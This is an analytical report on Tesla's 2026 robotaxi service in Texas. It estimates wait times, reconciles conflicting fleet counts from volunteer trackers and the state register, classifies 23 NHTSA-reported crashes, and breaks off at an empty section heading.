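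An app has good reason to refuse bookings when a fleet is this small. A "high service demand" message is annoying, but it lets people call an Uber instead of joining a long queue. With the same three cars and three requests an hour, and the usual simplifying assumption that job lengths vary a lot, 57% of riders in such a queue would have to wait for a car to come free. Those riders would wait an hour on average before the car started driving to them.

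### Longer hours and a larger area with the same cars

The effect of longer hours on such a fleet depends on what the cars would otherwise be doing. If they would stand idle in a depot all evening with full batteries, running them later does not affect daytime riders. But cars need charging and cleaning, and remote staff have to be on shift. If these needs limit each car to a fixed number of hours a day, a longer day means fewer cars on the road at any one time. Three cars running for eight hours provide 24 car-hours, which is enough for only two cars at a time over twelve hours.

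Doubling the service area makes the average drive to the rider 41% longer, because distance grows with the square root of the area. *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems* stresses that a car on its way to one passenger cannot carry another, so longer drives leave fewer cars free, which makes the next drive longer still. A larger area also contains more people who might want a ride.

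The table starts from the same three cars and changes one thing at a time, except in the fourth and fifth rows, where the longer drives also raise the time per job from 45 to 50 minutes.

| Situation | Riders who find no car | Average drive for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars, 30 square miles, three requests an hour | 25% | 12 minutes |
| Longer day, so only two cars at a time | 44% | 13 minutes |
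| Busy evening with five requests an hour | 43% | 12 minutes |
| Twice the area, same number of requests | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Twice the area, twice the requests | 53% | 18 minutes |
| Six cars instead of three | 2% | 8 minutes |

Running the same number of cars for longer hours mostly makes it harder to get one at all. Enlarging the service area mostly lengthens the drive to the rider, but if the larger area also attracts more customers, both problems get worse and more than half of requests fail.

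Doubling the fleet almost removes the problem. Larger fleets also cope better with random bunches of requests, which even out as the numbers grow. With thirty cars and thirty requests an hour, each car has as much work as in the first row, but only 2.5% of riders find no car. In the Manhattan study, 8,000 cars could serve about 95% of requests at peak demand, when more than 29,000 people an hour wanted a taxi. That is nearly four requests per car per hour, compared with one in the example here, though short trips in a dense city account for some of the difference.

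Waymo's Austin service provides a rough check on the distance formula. Waymo had more than 250 cars there, and Electrek put its service zone at 90 square miles in March. If a quarter of those cars were free, the formula gives a drive to the rider of about three minutes, at the low end of the three to six minutes that riders reportedly waited. A peak-time wait of 10 minutes would mean only about six cars were free. Both results are believable, which suggests that the assumed speed and detour factor are about right.

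The formula gives a rough idea of how few Tesla cars were free in April. A typical wait of 15 minutes over 244 square miles corresponds to about seven idle cars at 15 mph, or about three at 25 mph, which may be more realistic in the suburbs. These estimates are loose, partly because the wait shown in the app may be for a car that still has a few minutes left of someone else's ride, according to Robotaxi Tracker's methodology.

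The changes in Austin were milder than the table might suggest, at least while the monitored cars remained. A rider in Pflugerville could already get a monitored car, and from 3 June could get a driverless one as well, so waits in the outer suburbs may have shortened. Riders near South Congress Avenue, who until then had the driverless cars to themselves, probably waited longer. The evening service added driverless cars at hours when only monitored ones had been running. It would have lengthened daytime waits only if Tesla took cars off the day shift to provide it.

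Robotaxi Tracker's automatic checks could have shown which of these effects was larger. But by 27 May, a week before the extension, the Austin page of its *Live wait times* carried a notice that Tesla tracking was down "because the provider is blocking data collection".

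## How many cars there were

At the end of May 2026, Tesla probably had between 33 and 42 driverless cars in Texas, plus a few that still carried a safety monitor. Volunteers had reported 33 driverless cars over the previous 30 days, and Tesla had registered 42 vehicles with the state. Published figures for that month ranged from 20 to 663, mostly because they counted different things.

### How Robotaxi Tracker counts cars

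Most of these figures come from Robotaxi Tracker, a site created by Ethan McKanna, who was a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University when Electrek interviewed him in December 2025. The site had found 32 different Model Ys by then.

The site's car counts depend on volunteers, unlike its waiting times. According to Robotaxi Tracker's methodology, someone who spots a robotaxi signs in and submits the licence plate, at least one photo and the service area. An administrator checks the plate's format, looks at the photo and rules out duplicates before adding the car. Riders can also log trips, with a screenshot as evidence. Every car has a "first spotted" and a "last spotted" date, and each new sighting or trip updates the "last spotted" date. The site deletes the photos after approval to protect users' privacy, so outsiders cannot recheck old entries.

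The dates allow two kinds of count. A cumulative count includes every car the site has ever verified, even if Tesla has since retired it, so the count falls only when an administrator removes a duplicate. An active count includes only the cars that someone reported in the last 7 or 30 days. It can fall because Tesla withdrew a car, the car stood idle, or nobody happened to report it.

Voronoi's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Fleet Is Nearly 100 Cars in One City* counted about 97 cars in Austin, but that total included every car that Robot Safety Tracker had logged there in ten months, whether or not it was still in use. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* used a different site, Robotaxi Tracker, which on 13 May listed 48 cars carrying riders in Austin and another 56 as inactive. The combined total of 104 is close to Voronoi's figure, but more than half of those cars were no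 longer in use.

The methodology gives no rule for classifying a car as driverless. Remarks from McKanna that The Next Web quoted in September suggest that the site marks each plate as supervised or unsupervised. Because the mark applies to the car rather than the ride, a car that ran without a monitor one day and with one the next could still count as driverless. An empty front seat doesn't prove that a car is in passenger service, because Tesla also tested cars with nobody on board. The site tries to exclude test cars from its count of "rider vehicles", and on 13 May it listed 38 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seaters without a steering wheel, as a separate test fleet in Austin.

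McKanna interned on Tesla's Robotaxi team in the summer of 2026, as The Next Web also noted. The site's later figures therefore call for some caution, but the counts from April and May probably predate the internship.

### Whether the fleet shrank

In late May, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* reported that Tesla had 20 active driverless cars, down from 25 a month earlier. Carscoops repeated the report. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* described a steeper drop, from a peak of 39 in mid-May.

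Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* gave the figure of 25. CleanTechnica saw the figure of 39 on the site, and it was still there on 29 May, when Dnistran cited it in *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That*. The table lists all the driverless counts.

| Date | What the site counted | Austin | Dallas | Houston | Total |
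|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Ever verified | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Late April | Seen in the last 7 days | – | – | – | About 17 |
| 3 May | Ever verified | 21 | 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 13 May | Ever verified | 27 | 5 | 6 | 39 |
| 26 May | Seen in the last 30 days | – | – | – | 33 |
| 26 May | Seen in the last 7 days | 14 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 29 May | Ever verified | – | – | – | 39 |

CleanTechnica's city figures add up to 38, not 39. The reader who told CleanTechnica about the site put the Austin count at "something like 28", so CleanTechnica's Austin figure was probably one too low.

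The 39 cars that CleanTechnica described as "on the road today" are almost certainly a cumulative count. Dallas Express had reported the 3 May total of 32 as "cumulative verified vehicles", with the same five in Dallas and six in Houston that CleanTechnica found ten days later. The total was also still 39 three days after the active count was 20, which is very unlikely if it included only active cars.

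Both versions of the story compare a cumulative count with an active one. On a like-for-like comparison, the driverless fleet did not shrink. The number of cars seen in seven days rose from about 17 to 20. The number seen in 30 days was 33 in late May. It was at most 25 in late April, because the site had verified only 25 driverless cars in total by then. Three more cars in a weekly count is weak evidence of growth, but the 30-day count rose by at least eight.

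Electrek also wrote that the driverless fleet had peaked in late March or early April. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimate at the end of March that only four to eight cars were running without a monitor.

CleanTechnica's figure for driverless cars in Austin fell from 27 in mid-May to 20 on 3 June, possibly for the same reason. The 27 was a cumulative count, which would not normally fall.

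### Idle cars and missed sightings

If the cumulative total was 39 on 26 May, as it was before and after, the weekly count left out 19 known driverless cars. Six of them had not been seen for more than 30 days, and 13 had been seen during the month but not in the last week. Tesla may have retired or parked some of the six. It is harder to tell whether the other 13 were still in service, because a car can easily go a week without being reported.

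Missed sightings alone could explain why the site showed 20 active cars over a week but 33 over 30 days. Suppose that Tesla ran 34 driverless cars all month, with none idle or withdrawn, and that reports came in at random, at an average of 0.9 per car per week. The chance that nobody reports a given car in a week is e^(−0.9), or 41%, so the site would show about 20 active cars. Over 30 days the chance falls to about 2%, and the site would show about 33.

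This doesn't prove that all 34 cars were running. The fleet would look much the same if a third of the cars were in the workshop in any given week. The assumed rate of reporting is also lower than the actual rate just after the launch in Dallas and Houston. According to Dallas Express, users had logged 81 rides in the two cities by 3 May, or about three and a half per car per week. But fans were seeking out the cars in those first weeks, and one fan can log several rides in the same car in an evening, which gives no information about the other cars.

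### The cars with people in them

Tesla's whole ride-hailing fleet shrank, but by less than Electrek reported. Electrek compared 34 active cars of all kinds, counted over seven days, with 165 in April, counted over 30 days. Carscoops reported a 30-day count of 92 for late May.

| Cars seen | 30 days to late April | 30 days to late May | 7 days to 26 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, driverless | At most 25 | 33 | 20 |
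| Texas, with a monitor | At least 33 | 7 | 5 |
| Bay Area, with a driver | 107 | 52 | 9 |
| Total | 165 | 92 | 34 |

The number of monitored cars is the total minus the other rows. It fell by the largest percentage, partly because Tesla was removing monitors from cars, which moved those cars to the row above. But the Texas total also fell, from 58 to 40, so either Tesla stopped running some of its monitored cars or fewer people reported them.

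The weekly figures are consistent with what Bloomberg's reporter experienced in Austin. If all five monitored cars were there, alongside 14 driverless ones, about a quarter of rides would have had a monitor. The reporter had a monitor on three rides out of ten.

In the Bay Area, 52 different cars were seen in 30 days but only 9 in the last week, a ratio of 5.8. Thirty days contain about 4.3 weeks, so if conditions are steady, the monthly count can be at most about 4.3 times the count for a typical week. Missed sightings at a constant rate can't explain the higher ratio, so something changed in the last week. Tesla may have cut the service sharply, or volunteers may have stopped reporting. Tesla's block on the site's waiting-time data shouldn't have affected sightings directly, since volunteers report those, but it may have given them less reason to visit the site.

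Dnistran put the Bay Area fleet at roughly 580 cars "offering rides". That figure is probably cumulative too. Dallas Express found 663 Teslas in all categories on the site on 3 May. About 100 of them, not counting test cars, were in Austin. Only about a quarter of the 663 had been active in the month to late April.

### The Texas register

The first official number came on 28 May, when the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' new register of automated vehicles showed 42 from Tesla and 577 from Waymo. Bloomberg first reported the figures in an article that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By 9 June, Tesla had 59 and Waymo had more than 600, according to another Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal.

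The register exists because of *S.B. No. 2807*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025. Until then, Texas required little more of driverless cars than a recording device, insurance and the ability to obey traffic laws. The new law requires companies to get the department's authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Operating without it is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the last of the state's detailed rules came into force.

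To get an authorisation, a company must state that each of its vehicles:

- can obey Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law;
- can bring itself to a safe stop if that system fails;
- is registered and titled in Texas;
- carries the required insurance.

It must also certify that it has given the Department of Public Safety a plan for police, fire and ambulance crews. Finally, it lists the identification number, year, make and model of every vehicle it "intends to operate" (Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles*, 2025).

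Companies declare all of this themselves, and the department has to approve any complete application. When a member of the public asked for a driving test, the department said it had no authority to require one. Registration is therefore no evidence that a car drives well. But a company that registers a car is claiming that it is at least Level 4, because the law defines an automated vehicle that way. Quartz (2026) pointed out that Tesla had called most of its cars Level 2 in earlier filings and had not explained how it arrived at Level 4 for the Texas fleet.

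### Why registered does not mean in service

A company can register a car and leave it in a depot. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an authorisation costs nothing and does not expire, and the company adds and deletes vehicles on its own list. The company declares which vehicles it intends to operate, and nobody checks how often each one goes out.

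The register can also undercount the cars in service. A company has 30 days to report a new vehicle, so some cars could have been carrying passengers before they appeared on the list. This seems less likely than overcounting, at least over longer periods, because the department can immediately suspend the authorisation of a company that fails to update its list, whereas a company loses nothing by listing a car it doesn't use. The gap between the register and riders' counts was very clear by late November, when Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas and riders had logged 518, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*.

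Avride had 317 vehicles on the register, Nuro 47 and Zoox 35, so Tesla ranked behind Avride and Nuro. The same caution applies to these figures. The register includes companies that were still testing as well as those with customers, so the counts don't show how large each company's service was.

It is also unclear whether Tesla's 42 cars included any with a safety monitor. The law defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road. Tesla could argue that a car with a monitor has a human driver and needs no authorisation, but it could also have registered such cars as a precaution. A person who steers the car from elsewhere does not count as a human driver, as the department confirmed when Austin asked about remote operators.

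### How many cars the volunteers missed

Robotaxi Tracker warns that its totals "may significantly undercount the actual fleet size". An undercount is likely because a car enters the count only after someone has photographed it and uploaded the picture, and an administrator has approved it. The site was bound to be slowest to count new cars and cars in outlying suburbs, where few enthusiasts live. An undercount would make Tesla's record look worse than it was, so Tesla's supporters reasonably objected to headlines about 20 cars.

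The volunteers' counts can be checked against the register, which listed 42 cars. If Tesla registered only its driverless cars, the volunteers' cumulative total of 39 was 93% of the official one. Some of the 39 may have been out of service, though, and therefore missing from the register. The 33 cars seen within 30 days were 79% of the official total. Either result is good for a group of amateurs. The weekly count of 20 was less than half the official total, so it is a poor estimate of how many cars Tesla had, though a reasonable measure of how visible the fleet was in one week.

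The site also estimates the fleet without relying on sightings. It takes the waits the app shows at fixed points and works out the smallest number of cars that could produce them. If the app offers a car in four minutes at two places twenty minutes apart, there must be at least two cars. The site calculates a low and a high estimate this way and publishes a value between them. This method undercounts too, because cars that are charging or offline don't affect the waits, and an inflated wait makes one car seem able to cover a larger area than it can. It stopped being useful for Tesla once the company blocked the data.

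### The Austin city figure

In spring 2026, Austin officials said Tesla had about 50 cars in the city and Waymo had more than 250. They probably relied on what the companies told them. Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles. Austin asked a state department to clarify whether companies must report fleet sizes and local counts to cities, and the department replied that this was outside its authority. The state's register doesn't show which city a car operates in.

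The City of Austin's figures were round numbers from the start. A city slide from mid-2025 lists about 20 Teslas and more than 100 Waymos. City staff gave the council the same numbers that July and described the Teslas as cars picking up riders, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council presented with update on driverless cars*.

The city's figure of about 50 is close to the 48 rider cars that Robotaxi Tracker listed in Austin on 13 May. Only 27 or 28 of those were driverless, so the city must also have been counting cars with safety monitors.

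Waymo had about five times as many cars as Tesla by the city's figures, and nearly 14 times as many by the state's. Both can be right. Waymo's 577 vehicles covered four Texas cities, and Tesla had only about a dozen cars outside Austin, so Waymo's lead was much larger there. The state figure may also leave out Tesla's monitored cars.

### All the figures together

| Tesla cars | Where | Date | Source | What the figure counts |
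|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 | Austin | April | Axios, from Robotaxi Tracker | Cars with and without a monitor |
| About 50 | Austin | Spring | City officials | Cars with and without a monitor, rounded |
| 48 | Austin | 13 May | CleanTechnica, from Robotaxi Tracker | Rider cars not listed as inactive |
| 39 | Texas | 13 and 29 May | CleanTechnica and Dnistran, from Robotaxi Tracker | Driverless cars ever verified |
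| 33 | Texas | 30 days to late May | Carscoops, from Robotaxi Tracker | Driverless cars that someone reported |
| 20 | Texas | 7 days to 26 May | Electrek, from Robotaxi Tracker | Driverless cars that someone reported |
| 34 | Texas and Bay Area | 7 days to 26 May | Electrek, from Robotaxi Tracker | The same 20, plus cars with a monitor or driver |
| 42 | Texas | 28 May | State register | Vehicles Tesla declared it intended to operate |
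| 59 | Texas | 9 June | State register | The same, 12 days later |
| 663 | All areas | 3 May | Dallas Express, from Robotaxi Tracker | Every Tesla tracked, in all categories |

The official total could have risen from 42 to 59 without Tesla adding any cars. On 13 May Robotaxi Tracker listed 48 rider cars in Austin, five in Dallas and six in Houston, which also makes 59. The match may be a coincidence. But Tesla opened its whole Austin zone to driverless cars on 3 June, and it may have registered its monitored cars as it prepared to run them without monitors.

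The fleet grew substantially later, and by early September the tracker showed more than 200 driverless Teslas across Texas and Florida, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

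## What the crash reports say

Tesla reported 17 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. All of them happened in Austin, mostly at walking pace or less, and every car had a safety monitor on board. In eight crashes, another road user hit the Tesla. In five, the Tesla touched something stationary while the driving system was in control, and in two, a remote operator was driving. The last two, a collision with a dog and a punctured tyre, are harder to classify.

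### Which crashes Tesla has to report

Tesla sends its crash reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, under the agency's Standing General Order. The order requires about a hundred named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla's service opened in Austin.

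The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision.

A company must report a crash if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Otherwise, the data would omit crashes in which a person took over just before the impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30 seconds by the time a handover takes and possible confusion about who or what is in control. The rule also covers crashes under remote driving if the software was engaged within that period.

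The deadline depends on how serious the crash was.

| Deadline | Crashes involving an automated driving system |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a tow-away |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and cheaper ones if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

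Under the monthly rule, the company must report a robotaxi scraping a kerb, however small the damage, but nobody has to report another car rolling into a stationary robotaxi and doing $500 of damage. The reports therefore probably overstate the share of Tesla's bumps in which the Tesla hit something. NHTSA designed the reporting limits to filter out many minor crashes because it found them less useful for spotting defects. Under the previous version of the rule, companies had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, and the most serious ones within a day, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

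Level 2 cars are subject only to the five-day reporting rule, and for them a tow-away alone doesn't trigger a report. A Tesla with a driver in the Bay Area could scrape a pole without the company having to report it, so the 17 crashes can't be compared with the number reported for that service.

### The missing narratives

Each report has fixed fields, such as the month, the city, the car's speed and the type of object, and a narrative in the company's own words. A company may claim that three parts of the report are confidential business information: the driving software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow and bracket only the words that need protection.

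Tesla withheld every crash narrative in full. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, it was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility described their crashes in detail. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public, because competitors could use the data to assess its progress.

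On 4 May 2026 Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, objected to the rule that allowed this. It accepted that some technical details might be trade secrets but argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA replied later that month that federal law limited what it could release. It left the order unchanged but said it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

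By then the public could read Tesla's narratives, which had appeared in NHTSA's data in mid-May. Tesla had dropped its confidentiality claims about two months earlier. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11687* (2026), from a website that copies NHTSA's crash records, shows an updated narrative in which Tesla says it removed the confidential information on 20 March. The objection from Consumer Reports therefore can't have prompted that decision.

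Competitors could probably have learned little from these texts. Most are a few sentences long, and they do not explain why the software acted as it did. Bad publicity was a more realistic risk, but on the whole the release helped Tesla. Before it, readers could easily have taken an entry such as "SUV, 2 mph" to mean that a robotaxi had driven into an SUV, when the SUV had hit the robotaxi from behind.

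### The 17 crashes

The table groups the crashes by cause and combines the narratives Electrek printed with NHTSA's records. The speed given is the Tesla's just before the crash.

| Month | Speed | What happened | Injury | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Another road user hit the Tesla** | | | | |
| July 2025 | 0 mph | SUV crept into it from behind at a red light | Damage only | Software |
| July 2025 | 2 mph | SUV hit it from behind in a right-turn lane | Minor, with hospital treatment | Software |
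| September 2025 | 6 mph | Car reversed into it, going the wrong way in a parking lot | Damage only | Software |
| September 2025 | 0 mph | Pedicab clipped its mirror at a red light | Damage only | Software |
| November 2025 | 0 mph | Motor scooter hit its rear at a red light | No injury | Software |
| January 2026 | 0 mph | Turning city bus sideswiped it at a red light | Damage only | Software |
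| March 2026 | 0 mph | Car drove into it from behind in a left-turn lane | Damage only | Software |
| March 2026 | 0 mph | Pickup drove into it from behind at a stop sign | Damage only | Software |
| **The Tesla touched something stationary** | | | | |
| September 2025 | 6 mph | Metal chain at a parking lot entrance | Damage only | Software |
| October 2025 | 18 mph | Trailer hitch sticking out into the street | Damage only | Software |
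| January 2026 | 1 mph | Electrical pole, while reversing out of a blocked alley | Damage only | Software |
| January 2026 | 2 mph | Kerb, while reversing into a parking space | Damage only | Software |
| January 2026 | 4 mph | Parked tow truck on a narrow street | Damage only | Software |
| **Remote driving** | | | | |
| July 2025 | 8 mph | Metal fence | Minor, without hospital treatment | Remote operator |
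| January 2026 | 9 mph | Construction barricade | Damage only | Remote operator |
| **Unclear** | | | | |
| September 2025 | 27 mph | Dog ran into the road | No injury | Software |
| December 2025 | 17 mph | Tyre burst on uneven pavement, then touched a kerb | Damage only | Software |

The puncture almost certainly happened in December, as Electrek reported, although *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) put it in January. CBS News reported that the five latest crashes then in the data had happened in December and January, and the puncture is the only one of the 17 that could be the December crash. The puncture is also missing from the January 2026 entries in Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*.

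### Whether most were someone else's fault

Electrek concluded that most of the crashes "were not the fault of the autonomous system". Its later article, *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, described most of them as rear-endings and sideswipes by inattentive human drivers. The reports don't quite support that stronger claim, because other road users hit the Tesla in eight of the 17 cases.

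The difference comes partly from the two crashes that happened under remote driving. They count against Tesla, because the remote operators work for the service, but not against the driving software. The rest of the difference depends on how one classifies the crashes involving the dog and the tyre.

| How the two unclear cases count | Not Tesla's fault | Not the software's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both against Tesla | 8 of 17 (47%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
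| One each way | 9 of 17 (53%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Both in Tesla's favour | 10 of 17 (59%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |

The software was not to blame for most of the 17 crashes, even if both unclear cases are counted against it. Alvarez labelled both as contacts by the driving system, which gives eight crashes caused by others, seven by the software and two by remote operators. Most of the crashes were "not Tesla's fault" only if at least one of the unclear cases is attributed to others instead.

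The crash with the dog is probably the easier one to excuse. The Tesla was approaching a green light in the centre lane when the dog ran into the intersection from the right. The car slowed and steered left, but the dog ran towards it and hit the bottom of the bumper, which pushed the dog into the path of a van. Someone later saw the dog running away. Many attentive human drivers would have hit it too, but the narrative doesn't include how far away the dog was when it became visible, so nobody outside Tesla can check whether the car reacted quickly enough.

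The report on the flat tyre doesn't describe how bad the uneven pavement was or whether the car had room to steer around it, so it's unclear whether a good driver would have avoided it. The car's response seems reasonable. It slowed down and pulled over, and the flat tyre touched the kerb on the way.

One of the eight crashes attributed to others is also debatable. The Tesla stopped to yield in the right-turn lane, then crept forward at up to 2 mph while still yielding, and an SUV hit it from behind. Drivers are normally expected to leave room for this, but a car that starts to move and then hesitates can mislead the driver behind, who may already be looking left for a gap in traffic. Electrek asked whether the software's caution contributed. NHTSA acknowledges that, in general, automated driving can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. The other seven crashes are much clearer,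 since the Tesla was stationary in six and steering away from a wrong-way car in the seventh.

The narratives are Tesla's descriptions, which NHTSA collects to look for defects. They are not official findings of fault. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13648* (2026) lists the Austin Police Department as an investigating agency for the bus crash, so there should be an independent account of it. Several of the other records list no investigating agency.

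### The collisions with stationary objects

The five crashes in which the car hit something stationary while the software was driving are the most useful evidence about how it drove, because there was no other moving vehicle to blame. Four of the five happened at 6 mph or less, and two of the five happened while the car was reversing. In the fastest, the Tesla had turned left onto a residential street, and its mirror caught the hitch of a dump trailer parked in a driveway with the hitch over the road.

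Electrek saw a weakness in detecting small or unusual obstacles, and suspected that radar and ultrasonic sensors would have helped. That fits the chain and the hitch, which are thin and easy to miss. It fits the other crashes less well, because a wooden electrical pole and a tow truck are large, and kerbs are common. In those cases the software may have detected the object but misjudged the gap by a few inches. The narrative of the tow truck crash, in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13644* (2026), describes very little room between the truck and a car parked opposite. The reports don't distinguish between failing to detect an object and misjudging the distance to it, although the two problems would need different fixes.

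Human drivers have many scrapes like these and report few of them, so five in nine months is not obviously a bad record. But people who reverse into poles usually do so because the view is poor or they didn't look, and neither explanation applies well to a car with cameras on all sides.

### Injuries and speeds

Nobody was reported hurt in 15 of the 17 crashes. Thirteen of those caused only property damage, and the other two, which involved the dog and the motor scooter, were coded as "no injury". The remaining two crashes each caused a minor injury, one of which needed hospital treatment.

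The hospital case involved the SUV in the right-turn lane. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought medical evaluation. Electrek's summary calls this a "hospitalization", but the narrative doesn't mention a hospital stay. In the other case, a remote operator drove the car into the fence. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was probably the monitor.

CBS News earlier reported that the two injury crashes happened in July and October. The current data show both in July, and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11986* (2026) lists the October crash, which involved a trailer hitch, as property damage only. Tesla may have corrected its report since.

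In the reported crashes, the Teslas' average speed was 5.9 mph and their median speed was 2 mph. These figures may understate the severity of the crashes because they leave out the other vehicle's speed. If a pickup hits a stationary Tesla, the Tesla's speed is recorded as 0 mph whether the pickup was going 5 mph or 50. The injury data are a better guide to severity, and they suggest that most of the impacts were light.

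Six of the cars had at least one passenger, and none of those crashes caused an injury. Ten had no passengers, and the accounts don't show whether the car in the crash involving a dog had any. Robotaxis drive empty between customers, and Tesla also tested cars without passengers, so the total covers more driving than paid rides alone.

### Why Reuters counted 15

In May, Reuters reported 15 crashes since August, but the table shows 14 from August to March. The other three of the 17 crashes happened in July.

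Reuters probably used an earlier release of the data, without the two crashes from March, which leaves 15 from July to January. "Since August" would then refer to when the reports came in, because monthly reports on July crashes were due by 15 August. Reuters may instead have counted from August to April, because Tesla had one crash in April. But Tesla had until 15 May to report that crash, so it is less likely to have been in the data Reuters saw.

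### A safety monitor in every car

All 17 crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car, so the reports are weak evidence of how the software would have performed alone. A monitor can prevent a crash by stopping the car, but NHTSA does not require companies to report successful interventions or near misses. In its May notice, it declined to add that requirement because of the extra work for companies.

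It is unclear how much the monitors did. None of the narratives Electrek printed mentions a monitor braking or steering. In most cases they could have done little, since a person in a stationary car can't stop a pickup from driving into it. In the scrapes, an attentive monitor might have stopped the car before it hit the pole. But Tesla's monitors normally sat in the passenger seat, where it is hard to judge a gap on the far side of the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that the monitor was behind the wheel in both remotely driven crashes, but the narratives record only that one was present.

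Tesla ran only a handful of cars without monitors during the last two months of this period, and none of them appears among the 17. This doesn't show that they were safer, because so few cars would probably have had no crashes in two months even if they had driven somewhat worse than the others.

### Reports since March

Tesla reported at least six more crashes between April and June 2026, all with property damage only.

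| Month | City | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Austin | 0 mph | Pickup drove into the Tesla from behind at a red arrow |
| May | Dallas | 5 mph | The Tesla hit a chain across a parking lot entrance |
| May | Houston | 2 mph | The Tesla hit a tree stump under remote driving |
| May | Austin | 0 mph | Construction truck reversed into the Tesla |
| June | Austin | 0 mph | SUV reversed into the Tesla in a parking lot |
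| June | Austin | 0 mph | SUV changing lanes hit another car, then the Tesla |

The last of these comes from Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15809* (2026), which Tesla filed in July, and brings the total to 23. By 1 September, Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* also included some crashes from July. Four of them involved Teslas, but all four cars were using driver assistance. The July data were still incomplete, and these figures do not cover the fleet's rapid growth from September.

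Other road users caused four of the six new crashes. Of all 23 crashes, others caused twelve, six involved a Tesla touching something stationary while its software was driving, three happened under remote driving and two are unclear. By June, then, most of the crashes (52%) were not Tesla's fault, even with both unclear cases counted against the company. But if the Tesla's creeping in the right-turn lane counts as a cause of that crash, the number caused by others falls to eleven, which is less than half.

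In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15017*, the April crash is the last one whose narrative mentions a safety monitor. The other five narratives mention only whether there were passengers. By Tesla's account, its cars in Dallas and Houston had no monitors, and most of those in Austin had none by late May, so these five crashes are probably the first reported for its driverless cars. The form's field for the type of driver or operator doesn't settle this, because Tesla entered "None" even for cars with a monitor on board.

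The Dallas crash is the most revealing of the new cases because it repeats an earlier one. In September 2025, a Tesla in Austin with a monitor and a passenger on board turned left into a parking lot entrance at 6 mph and hit a metal chain. In May 2026, another Tesla, in Dallas, turned right into an entrance at 5 mph and hit what Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15399* (2026) describes as "a thin metal chain that was blocking the entrance". Either Tesla did not fix the problem in the eight months between the crashes, or its fix did not prevent the second one.

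The car in Dallas could have avoided the crash by detecting the chain, or by recognising earlier that the entrance was closed and going elsewhere. Probably nobody was on board to stop it. The damage was slight, and human drivers hit chains too. Two collisions are too few to work out how often the cars failed in this way.

### Errors and late reports

Tesla made several mistakes in its forms. When it released the narratives, it wrongly reported an airbag deployment and a tow for the first chain collision and filed a correction. Alvarez notes a similar correction for the crash into the fence. In the narrative of the June parking lot crash, the Tesla stops behind the SUV, but Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15342* (2026) lists the Tesla's movement as "Backing". Electrek thought the car might have been trying to get out of the way. If so, the SUV's driver was still the main cause, but the narrative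 left out part of what happened.

The recorded times of day also look unreliable. The three crashes in May happened in three different cities, yet their recorded times are 14:19, 14:24 and 14:26, and the June parking lot crash is recorded at 14:32. Times this close are very unlikely to be a coincidence. An employee may have entered the time they filled in the form instead of the time of the crash. The data therefore can't show whether Tesla's cars, which rely on cameras, crashed more often after dark.

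NHTSA has declined to require independent checks of the reports because checking would delay them, but it compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints from the public. Missing reports are probably less of a problem for robotaxis than for privately owned cars, since the operator has data from the car and often an employee in it.

Late reports are a more realistic concern. By October 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the order, after finding numerous reports of crashes that happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. NHTSA's letter to Tesla that month, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), covers the company's reports in general and does not single out the Robotaxi service. If some of the service's reports were late too, the total of 23 for the period up to June could still rise.

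## Remote driving and the crashes that happened under it

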